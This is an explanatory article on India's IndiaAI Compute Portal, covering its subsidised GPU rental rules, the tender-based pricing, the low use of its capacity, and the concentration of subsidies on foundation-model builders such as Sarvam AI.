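# The IndiaAI Compute Portal: India's subsidised national GPU access

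## What the portal is and how users get GPU time

The IndiaAI Compute Portal is an Indian government website where researchers, students, startups and public bodies rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Private cloud and data-centre companies own and run the chips. The government sets the prices by tender, decides who may rent, and pays part of the bill. The portal opened on 6 March 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs through its IndiaAI division.

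### The shortage and the plan of March 2024

Before the mission, an Indian startup or university that wanted to train a model had to find scarce chips and pay heavily for them. Baseline's *India invites bids for IndiaAI mission* gives an unattributed estimate that cloud GPUs cost twice as much in India as in countries with large stocks of them. Even international prices were steep for a small laboratory. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, cites US$3.67 to US$4.10 an hour at international cloud companies for one NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre GPU. At those rates, renting eight A100s around the clock for a month costs more than $21,000.

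MeitY wanted to expand computing capacity in India and make it affordable in key sectors, according to an internal document that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.3 billion) over five years. The government promised public infrastructure with at least 10,000 GPUs (PMIndia, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*).

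The IndiaAI Mission allocated the largest share of its money to compute. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the lower house of parliament on 4 December 2024 that compute would get 44 per cent, as Agrawal reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024). MeitY gave the upper house the full breakdown on 20 December, in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

| Pillar | What it is for | ₹ crore | Share |
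|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public-sector data in usable form | 199.55 | 1.9% |
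| Safe & Trusted AI | Responsible-AI tools and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The mission also houses the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

MeitY brought in companies to supply GPUs rather than spending the compute money on a state-owned cluster. India already has one such cluster, AIRAWAT, a supercomputer that the public research body C-DAC runs in Pune. The Centre for Society and Policy puts the unsubsidised price there at about ₹160 per GPU-hour (one GPU used for one hour). On 16 August 2024 the ministry invited companies to apply for empanelment, which is approval to sell a service at agreed rates with no promise of customers, and 19 of them bid, according to MeitY (2025). The state pays a share of a user's approved bill, and the provider buys the chips and keeps them running.

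The shortage has continued beyond the programme's first years. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Business Standard, October 2026) described AI companies that had funding but still struggled to secure chips, memory and power.

### What users can rent

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched the portal together with AIKosha, a public library of datasets and AI models. He said that the common facility already had 14,000 GPUs, with 4,000 more on the way, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. By his count, the programme had passed its target of 10,000 by the day the portal opened. But two weeks later, MeitY told the upper house in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) that companies had offered 14,517 GPUs, which doesn't mean that all of them were already running.

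Besides GPUs, users can rent storage, networking and software for managing AI models during development and use. IndiaAI also lists ready-made services for translation, transliteration, audio processing and reading text from images, so a public office that only wants to digitise documents does not need to train a model.

IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* suggests chips for different jobs and lists hourly prices, mostly from 13 March 2026. For signature detection or translation, it suggests NVIDIA's small L4, at ₹44.86 an hour. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, at ₹135.90, suits X-ray analysis or a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For training a foundation model, a large model that can later serve many tasks, it suggests a server with eight H100 chips, at ₹1,224 an hour in total. NVIDIA's newer B200 costs ₹323 an hour per chip,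 and AMD and Intel chips are also available.

On the price list, one H200 costs ₹140 an hour and eight cost ₹1,125, but two cost ₹510. A user who needs two would pay less by renting them separately, if the job can be split across machines. Presumably companies bid on each configuration separately and nobody bid low on the pair.

### Who may apply

IndiaAI sets separate conditions for seven classes of user. The last column below shows how many users in each class the Centre for Society and Policy found on the portal by November 2025.

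| Class | Conditions and documents | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and academic institutions | An h-index of 5 or more, or at least 150 citations, or a paper in an AI or allied journal with an impact factor above 2.5 | 62 |
| Startups and small or medium businesses | Government recognition as a startup; AI experience; annual revenue of ₹50 lakh or funding of ₹100 lakh | 33 |
| IndiaAI Fellows | Award of the fellowship | 4 |
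| Students | AI projects and a matching academic profile | 22 |
| Early-stage startups | Four years' AI experience, research included; a letter from IndiaAI's chief executive or a civil servant of joint secretary rank or above | 22 |
| Early-stage researchers | A research profile in AI and experience in AI or allied fields | 9 |
| Government entities | A letter from a director, managing director, general manager or other authorised officer | 42 |

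The most likely reading of IndiaAI's criteria is that one of the two letters applies to early-stage startups and the other to government entities, but this is not certain.

An h-index of 5 means having five papers with at least five citations each. Most people at the start of a research career don't meet that requirement, so there is a separate class for them. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade grants startup recognition to companies and partnerships that are no more than ten years old and whose turnover has never passed ₹100 crore. It typically issues the certificate within two working days. A young company will probably find it harder to meet the financial requirement, which is 5 million rupees (50 lakh) in yearly revenue or 10 million (100 lakh) in funding.

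The November 2025 figures add up to 194 users, but later totals conflict. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) put the number at just over 300 in February 2026, while IndiaAI's front page listed 197 "end users" in June 2026.

### One request from login to bill

To get the eight-H100 server for 30 days, someone at a recognised startup first logs in through Meri Pehchaan, the government's single sign-on, with an account from DigiLocker (the government's digital document wallet) or one of two similar services. They then fill in a registration form and upload the startup certificate and other proof of eligibility. The company can request compute only after an official has checked these.

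The request consists of a project proposal and a draft bill. IndiaAI wants the proposal to cover the technical approach and the expected impact. The applicant draws up the bill from the published rate list and states in the request whether it wants a subsidy. For example, using eight GPUs for 30 days (720 hours) at about ₹153 per GPU-hour comes to 5,760 GPU-hours and about ₹8.81 lakh.

IndiaAI states in its FAQ that it automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which is enough to run one GPU for almost seven months or the startup's eight-GPU server for 26 days. Larger requests go to the Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee (PMEC). The startup's request for 5,760 GPU-hours would go to the committee, but shortening the project by four days would qualify it for automatic approval.

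Trimming might not help, however. The Centre for Society and Policy read the end-user policy that MeitY issued in 2025 and found a narrower automatic route. In its account:

- Only senior researchers and IndiaAI Fellows get automatic approval, for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs, provided that capacity is free and they seek no subsidy.
- Students, faculty and early-stage researchers need an endorsement from an authorised person at their institution.
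- Startups need clearance from a centre of excellence under the MeitY Startup Hub.
- Any request for a subsidy goes to PMEC, whatever its size.

Part of this gap may not exist, since the endorsements could be the same check that IndiaAI describes at registration. The subsidy rule matters more because, if it holds, users who want the quick route must pay the full tender price, and most of the people MeitY designed the scheme for will need to go through the committee. IndiaAI partly concedes this elsewhere in its FAQ, where it lists "whether a subsidy is sought" among the factors that decide an allocation.

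PMEC judges each project on its clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience, then decides how much capacity and subsidy to grant. Typical grants are well above the automatic limit. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours a project, though a few very large grants could pull the average up.

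Applicants submit between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and PMEC publishes the approved list on the 10th of the following month or the next working day. A startup that applies on 1 March therefore waits 40 days, until 10 April, while one that applies on 25 March waits 16 days. A startup that misses the March window by a day waits 45 days, until 10 May. Small requests may not be instant either, since Takshashila Institution describes their automatic approval as monthly too.

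Approval lapses if the startup doesn't start work within 30 calendar days. IndiaAI publishes the awards in *Number of Our Users*, a public list showing the applicant, the type and number of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy, the bill and the deadline for starting work. After approval, the startup deals mainly with the provider, which provides technical support and collects the startup's share of the bill on its ordinary billing cycle. IndiaAI's security measures include multi-factor authentication, limits on which IP addresses can connect, and regular audits.

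These were the rules in June 2026. Business Standard outlined the same scheme that July, reporting that allocation depended on eligibility, hours and subsidy, and that larger requests went through an extra review. No later change is known.

### Who pays for what

The standard subsidy is up to 40 per cent of the approved compute cost, and the user pays the rest. The startup with the ₹8.81 lakh bill could get at most ₹3.53 lakh from the mission and would owe the provider at least ₹5.29 lakh, or about ₹92 per GPU-hour. PMEC can approve a smaller subsidy. Companies that the mission picked to build foundation models can get more, up to the whole bill, as Outlook Business reported in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

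That ₹92 is well above the price officials advertise. At the launch, Vaishnaw cited ₹67 an hour, and later accounts give ₹65 or ₹70. MeitY's average tender rate in March 2025 was ₹115, which the maximum subsidy of 40 per cent reduces to ₹69, so the advertised figure is evidently the fully subsidised price of an average GPU. The best chips cost more, with a B200 at ₹194 an hour even after the full subsidy.

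Most of the saving seems to come from the tender rather than the subsidy. An A100 that costs at least ₹319 an hour abroad, at the Centre for Society and Policy's exchange rate, costs ₹135.90 on the portal before any subsidy and about ₹82 with the full subsidy. The comparison is rough because the foreign list prices date from late 2024 and the Indian tender price from March 2026. The Centre also had support from Amazon Web Services, whose cloud business competes with the portal's providers. Still, a user who skips the subsidy to avoid the committee gets most of the discount.

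Everyone else still has to spend time getting access. Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank, argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, since cheap compute is limited and somebody has to ration it. It would rather users received vouchers to spend at any cloud company that meets open technical standards, on condition that they publish the models and datasets they produce. The portal does not currently require users to publish them.

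PMEC's calendar supports the complaint about delay. A wait of two to six weeks is tolerable for a university project but awkward for a startup in the middle of an experiment. Vouchers would let users move between providers and start immediately after an award, but someone would still have to decide who gets them and how many, which is PMEC's job today. The publication rule would also deter companies that plan to sell the model itself.

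## Does buying at the lowest bid produce capacity that people use?

By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had signed up 38,231 GPUs, nearly four times its target of 10,000. Officials say bidding also brought prices down to a level that no other country offers. But some bidders doubt they can keep selling at these rates, some took months to install what they had promised, and startups find the access rules hard to work with. Only a fifth of the portal's GPUs were in use that March, according to TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026).

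### The bidding rounds

MeitY opened the first round in August 2024, and 19 companies bid. The ministry invited 13 of them to present to a technical committee and opened the price bids of the 10 it passed on 22 January 2025, according to its *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

The ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, and many accounts still give that as the size of the first round. But a company could sell a chip through the portal only at the lowest price anyone had bid for it. MeitY announced those prices on 30 January and gave companies until 14 February to match them. *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025) reported that companies matched the prices for about 14,000 GPUs. MeitY's count for the round was 14,517 in March and had risen to 18,417 by May. MeitY did not explain the rise, but companies may have matched more of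 the prices in the meantime.

An unnamed official told Agrawal that more than 10,000 of these GPUs were already available at Yotta, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and companies that manage Amazon's cloud services. So MeitY passed its target mainly by opening up access to chips that companies already had. That was quick, but it added fewer GPUs to India's total than the count suggests.

In the second round, seven bidders added 15,916 GPUs, bringing the total to 34,333 on 30 May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Yotta alone offered 8,192 B200s, just over half of the added GPUs.

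*India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025) reported that officials expected the third round to lift the total to about 46,000 within two weeks. The round added about 3,850. In TelecomLive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*, IndiaAI's chief executive gave the breakdown as 2,500 from Sify, 1,300 from Locuz and 50 from Ishan Infotech, all existing providers. Vensysco cut its prices but offered no additional GPUs. StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure* reported that two other applicants, RackBank and Teleglobal, failed the technical stage. The three rounds total 38,183 GPUs, 48 fewer than the 38,231 that the junior minister gave on 25 March 2026 in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

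Some sources give larger totals. An undated IndiaAI list has 45,081 empanelled GPUs at 14 companies. Two of the companies account for most of the difference from 38,231. Ishan has 4,548 of Google's Trillium accelerators on the list, compared with 50 in the third round, and E2E has 3,401 GPUs, compared with about 1,256 in mid-2025. Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) gives 62,000 for the "broader" IndiaAI ecosystem. That is close to the sum of the 38,231 and the 25,000 that MeitY was seeking in early 2026, so it may include chips not yet delivered.

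Nine companies cleared the technical stage of the fourth round, and Yotta proposed 17,000 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. MeitY had issued a letter of intent by April 2026, but in July the portal still listed about 38,000 GPUs. In October officials described a "latest" round for 10,000 new GPUs, in which the government would buy five years of GPU time in advance. It isn't clear whether this is the fourth round on new terms or a fifth, and no result is known.

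### How one bid sets everyone's price

MeitY takes separate bids for each type of chip, each size of set and each rental period. The lowest bid becomes the L1 rate. The company that made it joins the panel first, and other bidders can offer the same option only if they match that rate. Since the second round, new bids have had to equal or undercut the existing L1 rate.

E2E set the first rate for one H100 SXM, the version built for large training servers, at ₹170 an hour on demand. A customer who committed to a year would pay ₹130 an hour. In the second round, Cyfuture bid ₹153 on demand, or about ₹92 for a user with the full 40 per cent subsidy.

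| On-demand L1 rate, ₹ an hour | January 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 SXM | 170 | 153 | −10% |
| One A100, 80 GB | 151 | 135.90 | −10% |
| One L40S | 75 | 67.50 | −10% |
| One AMD MI325X | 188 | 169.20 | −10% |
| One H200 SXM | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Eight A100s, 80 GB | 4,152.44 | 1,087.20 | −74% |
| Eight H100s, PCIe version | 9,966.09 | 2,008 | −80% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the government's case. Locuz had set both January rates about 11 per cent below the market price, presumably without a serious rival. The rates fell sharply once Cyfuture and Vensysco bid for the same sets.

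The 10 per cent cuts are less convincing. Cyfuture bid exactly 10 per cent below the old rates for four chips from three product generations and two manufacturers. Its costs for all four are unlikely to have been exactly a tenth below those rates, so it more probably started from the old rates and undercut them. TelecomLive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reported that the B200 rate also fell by exactly 10 per cent in the fourth round, from ₹323 to ₹290.70.

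Matching also lets a small bidder set the price for a large one. Cyfuture has 168 H100s on IndiaAI's list and Yotta has 8,192, yet the portal's price for a set of eight is Cyfuture's ₹1,224. Matching has also made the H200 cheaper than the H100, despite its larger memory, because NxtGen bid ₹140 for the H200 and Netmagic later repeated the figure.

Executives at some of the qualified bidders told TelecomLive that such prices may not last. The executives would gain from higher rates, but prices were also rising elsewhere. Amazon raised its price for reserved H200s by 15 per cent in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*.

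A rough calculation suggests that idle time hurts providers more than the rate does. An H100 rented at ₹153 an hour all year earns ₹13.4 lakh. Outlook Respawn puts the purchase price at $25,000 to $40,000 or more, roughly ₹24 lakh to ₹39 lakh. A fully booked chip would earn that back in about two to three years, before power, cooling and networking costs. A chip booked a fifth of the time would need nine years or more, but MeitY's empanelment lasts three years, with an option for a fourth.

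### The averages and the advertised discounts

MeitY told parliament in February 2025 that the average rate was ₹115.85 an hour, and ₹150 for what it called high-precision GPUs (*Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). It also said that 15,120 of the 18,693 GPUs on offer were high-precision. At ₹150 an hour, those would put the overall average above ₹121 even if all the others were free, so MeitY cannot have weighted both averages by the number of chips. It probably averaged the prices on the list, so that an Intel chip that hardly anyone offers counts as much as an H100.

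Officials now quote a subsidised price of ₹65, which implies an average tender rate of ₹108. The second-round cuts may explain this figure, although Business Standard still gave an average of nearly ₹115 after three rounds. Upstox, an Indian brokerage, described the launch price as "as low as" ₹67, which is misleading because, after the subsidy, a small L4 costs about ₹27 an hour and an H100 costs well over ₹67.

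A worse problem with the advertised discounts is that the market prices behind them are inconsistent. MeitY printed a "market price" beside each winning bid. For one H100 SXM, this was ₹480 an hour, so E2E's ₹170 was a discount of 65 per cent. For a set of eight, E2E still charged ₹170 per chip, but MeitY's market price was ₹11,208.48, or about ₹1,401 per chip, so the discount was 88 per cent.

Renting eight chips together doesn't normally triple the price of each one. The ₹11,208.48 is also exactly the market price that MeitY gave for eight H100s of the PCIe version, for which Locuz was the lowest bidder. MeitY seems to have used one list price for both products. Against eight times ₹480, the discount on the set is again 65 per cent, which is still large if customers were paying ₹480.

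### Who installed what

MeitY let companies bid with chips they had not yet bought, and gave first-round winners six months from 7 February 2025 to install them. The table shows five providers, with totals from IndiaAI's undated list and progress reports from Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

| Company | GPUs on the list | Some L1 rates it set, ₹ an hour | Installed by mid-2025 |
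|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 17,408, mostly H100s and B200s | B200: 323 | About half of its commitment |
| E2E Networks | 3,401, mostly H200s | H100 SXM: 170; L4: 50 | All of about 1,256 |
| Cyfuture | 1,232 of seven types | H100 SXM: 153; A100: 135.90 | 80 of 1,184 |
| NxtGen | 1,080, mostly H200s and MI325Xs | H200 SXM: 140; L40S: 75 | 51 per cent |
| Jio Platforms | 1,000: H200s and AMD MI300Xs | MI300X: 210.28 | None |

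E2E told Inc42 that it alone had every GPU ready on the first day and that others had relied on purchase orders. Jio and CtrlS had installed no GPUs. When IndiaAI complained, they replied that their deadline was 7 August, as Outlook Business reported in *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Cyfuture had installed only 80, but it had joined just weeks earlier and expected to finish within three or four months.

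Providers had installed 17,374 of the pool's 34,333 empanelled GPUs, and Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams* described a "supply crunch" as more teams sought access. No later installed total is known, so the March 2026 figure of 38,231 does not show how many GPUs were running.

The more active providers are expanding despite low rates, though they may expect to recover the investment from other customers. In September 2026, E2E signed a binding term sheet worth ₹1,000 crore with an unnamed Indian AI company (Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet*, 2026). Yotta plans to order 50,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs (Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*, 2026).

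### Idle chips and waiting startups

The Takshashila Institution counted 15,114 GPUs in use in February 2026, about 40 per cent of the pool. TelecomLive reported half that share a month later. One may have counted GPUs granted to users while the other may have counted GPUs actually running, but neither defines what it counted.

The approvals also suggest low use. By August 2026, the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to keep the pool's 38,231 GPUs busy for ten days. This total must exclude at least some of the companies building foundation models, since Sarvam AI's 4,096 H100s alone would use that many hours in about three months. But for ordinary startups and university groups, ten days of the pool's time is very little after 17 months.

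TelecomLive blamed slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. That same week Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, said that India might need 200,000 GPUs as AI reached millions more users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). By October another official had conceded that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, 2026, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*).

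Two weeks after that, startups told Business Standard that they could not get GPUs. Suppliers had promised Juspay, a payments company, delivery in three to six months. An investor at growX ventures said that an engineering team could lose a whole quarter if it had to wait three or four months for a GPU card.

Both accounts can be true, because many of these companies want something that the portal doesn't offer. The robotics company CynLr was waiting for cards to put in its own machines, so renting time in a distant data centre wouldn't help. Juspay made a profit of ₹62 crore in the year before its latest loss and is probably too big to qualify as a startup. Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures says very young companies often get free credits from cloud providers, so in their first year the portal would cost them more, even with its 40 per cent subsidy.

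Other companies could use the portal but find its terms awkward. For *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) interviewed Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, who complained of short contracts, uncertain prices and a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model). The limit can't apply to everyone, since MeitY publishes rates for rentals of up to a year. Kate also said that more than 60 per cent of startups asking for access want GPUs for inference (running a finished model). A company with a chatbot needs GPUs every day for as long as it has customers, so a grant for a fixed project suits it badly.

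Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told her that much of the hardware is better suited to inference than to training large models. That doesn't match IndiaAI's list, where H100s, H200s and B200s make up 72 per cent of the chips, but he may still be right about the chips that are installed and free. Large training runs also need thousands of connected chips in one place, and most providers list fewer than 1,000 H100s. Subbarao also wanted firmer guarantees of reliability, though the breakdowns he cited were at AIRAWAT, the state supercomputer, not at the portal's providers.

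Price is therefore a weak explanation for why chips sat idle in 2026. The tenders made GPU time cheap, but they did not guarantee providers customers or speed up approvals.

### Selling abroad and buying five years ahead

The government's first remedy is to encourage providers to sell capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. Providers asked for this, and officials told Business Standard that it would keep providers profitable until Indian demand grew. Foreign demand exists. *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order* (Yadav, 2026) reports that E2E won a 36-month order worth ₹136 crore in November 2026 from a foreign developer of foundation models. At the portal's H100 rate, that would pay for about 340 GPUs running continuously for the 36 months. It is unclear whether E2E will use chips from the IndiaAI pool.

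Foreign sales cost the state nothing and use chips that would otherwise sit idle. But a three-year export contract could tie up chips that an Indian startup will want next year. MeitY could require providers to reserve some capacity for portal users, but the officials mentioned no such condition.

Under the second remedy, the advance purchase, the government would buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and hand it out as people apply. Providers would get a steady income that they could show to investors, and users might wait less because the government would already have bought the GPU time.

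It would also be expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about ₹5,037 crore at ₹115 each. The mission's compute budget is ₹4,563 crore, and IndiaAI has already allocated ₹1,326 crore in subsidies, some of it presumably from that budget. A five-year commitment should lower the rate, and users who pay 60 per cent of the price would cover about ₹3,000 crore if they bought every hour. But newer chips cost more, and at the latest B200 rate the total would be about ₹12,700 crore, which is more than the entire mission's budget.

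The purchase moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to the state. If users took only a fifth of the hours, the government would pay ₹575 for each hour used, more than the ₹480 that MeitY gave as the market price for an hour on an H100. A smaller first purchase, close to what the committee already approves, would limit the loss while MeitY learns whether faster access brings in more users.

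## Should most of the subsidy go to a few model builders?

Nine model builders have received most of the compute subsidy that the IndiaAI Mission has committed. The news site ThePrint counted ₹1,275 crore in subsidies across 304 approvals on the portal up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen approvals for model builders accounted for ₹1,058 crore of that. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites these figures in arguing for wider access.

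| Recipients | Subsidy, ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model builders | 1,058 | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | about 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10.14 | 0.8% |
| Remainder, presumably other startups and small businesses | about 47 | 3.7% |

IndiaAI's own undated total is ₹1,326 crore, probably because it includes later awards.

Academics make up a much larger share of users than of spending. Researchers, students and fellows were half of the portal's 194 users in November 2025. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies had 78, startups and small businesses 46, and researchers or academic institutions 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*.

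ThePrint found researchers who had been awarded a subsidy of ₹18. The award was probably for one hour on one small L4 chip, since 40 per cent of that chip's hourly price is ₹17.94. Hardly anyone would write a project proposal for an hour of computing, so the applicants may have entered the hourly price where the form required the cost of the whole project. That would make the tiny award a fault of the form rather than a sign that the committee was ungenerous.

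Shares of the subsidy are also a poor guide to need, because most research projects cost far less than training a large model. ₹10 crore would cover the 40 per cent subsidy on about 370 projects of 5,000 hours each on an A100. The number of researchers who were refused, or who never applied because they didn't meet the citation requirement, matters more, but the public list covers only approved users. It also doesn't give each project's subject, so it can't be used to work out how much computing goes to AI safety research, for example.

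### Why Sarvam got 4,096 GPUs

The main argument for concentrating the subsidy is that a developer needs all the chips for a large training run at once, because thousands of them must constantly exchange results. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, was the first company the government chose from 67 applicants to build an Indian foundation model. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported that the company would receive 4,096 H100s for six months.

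If those chips were shared equally among the 237 projects the government had approved by August 2026, each project would get 17. A team with 17 H100s would need about 120 years to do the computing that Sarvam could do in six months.

Yotta supplied the chips, and the mission contributed ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business. The full bill was ₹246.71 crore, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a forum copy of a news report on IndiaAI's data. That is a weak source, but its figure is easy to check:

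- The subsidy is 40 per cent of the bill, the standard maximum.
- Six months, taken as 180 days, is 4,320 hours. For 4,096 GPUs that makes about 177 lakh GPU-hours.
- The bill divided by those hours is ₹139 per GPU-hour, which is plausible for six months because it lies between E2E's first-round rates of ₹170 on demand and ₹130 for a year.

Sarvam therefore seems to have paid an ordinary tender price and received an ordinary subsidy. The award was unusual only in its size. In mid-2025 it made up 88 per cent of the ₹111.85 crore in subsidies the mission had granted. By October 2026 the average model builder had received ₹118 crore, more than Sarvam's first award.

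### Does the state pay 40 per cent or the whole bill?

Before the government announced its choice, officials told the Economic Times that Sarvam would probably get about ₹200 crore of free computing, according to Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models*. A few months later, Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported that an unnamed source had told Moneycontrol that the state would pay all of the model builders' compute costs, and that the 40 per cent rate would apply to other work, such as inference. Yet Sarvam's recorded subsidy is 40 per cent, and in November 2026 its co-founder Pratyush Kumar still described the support as a 40 per cent discount.

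Both accounts could be right if the rest of the money comes from another source. Outlook Business described a separate ₹1,500 crore fund for model builders that includes grants and compute credits. The government also planned to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through convertible instruments, investments that can later turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* linked the stake to the subsidised compute and to a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion.

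The size of the planned stake fits a deal in which the state covers the whole bill and gets shares in return. At about ₹96 to the dollar, ₹98.68 crore would buy 0.7 per cent of a company worth $1.5 billion, while the full bill of ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.7 per cent. This is only a guess, because Sarvam may also have received later awards and convertible instruments often convert at a discount. It is not known whether the government has taken the stake.

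Shares would give taxpayers some return if Sarvam succeeds. They would also make the government part-owner of a company competing for its grants, which is awkward because a government committee decides who gets them.

Sarvam probably needs the help less than it did in 2025. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reports that the company raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to Indian-language AI startups in 2026. That is around ₹3,300 crore, or 13 times the cost of its first grant. Supporters of the subsidy could reply that investors came because Sarvam had already trained a model, which it could not have done so soon without the state's help. That is a good argument for the first grant but a weaker one for continuing at the same rate.

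### What the builders promised and produced

On 30 May 2025 the government added the startups Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai. The Press Information Bureau quoted Vaishnaw as saying at the announcement that "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few". The mission had received more than 500 proposals for foundation models and chose four in the first phase, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

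The government then selected a second group of eight, including the IT companies Fractal and Tech Mahindra, according to StartupTalky's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Fractal, Tech Mahindra and 6 Others*. By July 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

The first four builders' promises in the table come from Business Standard's *Push for more AI funds*. Most of the results come from Vaishnaw's answer to parliament in July 2026, as ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported it.

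| Builder | Promised model | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Open-source, 120 billion parameters, for public services | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket AI | Open-source, 120 billion parameters, for defence, health care and education | None known |
| Gnani.ai | Voice model, 14 billion parameters | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan.ai | Multilingual model for text-to-speech, 70 billion parameters | None known |
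| BharatGen, a consortium based at IIT Bombay | Not known | Multilingual models, including Param-1 with 2.9 billion parameters |

Sarvam has come closest to its promise, at least in size. Its model has 105 billion parameters, more than the 70 billion it first pitched and slightly fewer than it later planned. Kumar says Sarvam trained the model from scratch on the subsidised GPUs. The company is now working on a trillion-parameter model, again with the mission's support. However, a well-trained smaller model can beat a larger one.

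The list of builders also weakens the technical argument for concentration. Param-1 has less than 3 per cent as many parameters as Sarvam's largest model, and a team can train a model that size on far fewer chips. Eight of the 20 proposals are for small language models. There may be good reasons to fund these, such as better performance in Indian languages, but they don't need thousands of GPUs at once.

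ThePrint counted only nine model builders, although the government had selected 20 proposals. Some of those selected may not have requested GPUs yet, and ThePrint may have classified others as ordinary startups or public bodies.

### The missing GPU-hours

Sarvam's first grant alone is nearly twice the official total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for all 237 projects. The government gave parliament that total in July 2026, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* repeated it in August.

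If that total excludes the model builders, it omits a large number of GPU-hours. At Sarvam's rate of ₹139 per GPU-hour, the ₹1,058 crore they received would cover about 761 lakh GPU-hours if the state paid their whole bills, and about 1,900 lakh if it paid 40 per cent.

But a gap remains even without the model builders. All other users received about ₹217 crore. If that covered 40 per cent of their bills, and they used 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, their average price before the subsidy was about ₹580 an hour, compared with an average tender rate of about ₹115. Users approved between July and October received some of the money, but they would need to have received most of it to explain the gap.

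MeitY may instead have counted an hour on an eight-GPU server as one hour. Sarvam's grant would then be about 22 lakh hours, which fits inside the official total. An average price of several hundred rupees an hour would also make sense, since an eight-H100 server costs ₹1,224 an hour. This is speculation, and MeitY could settle it by publishing the hours for each project. Until it does, the 93.18 lakh figure is not a reliable measure of how much computing the mission has granted, or of how little the pool is used.

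### Would spreading the money help?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national goal, but they argue that an AI industry also needs companies that make chips, software libraries, datasets, applications and security products. They think a committee that picks a few winners is unlikely to discover which of these will succeed. They want cheap access for a very large number of experiments, knowing that many will fail.

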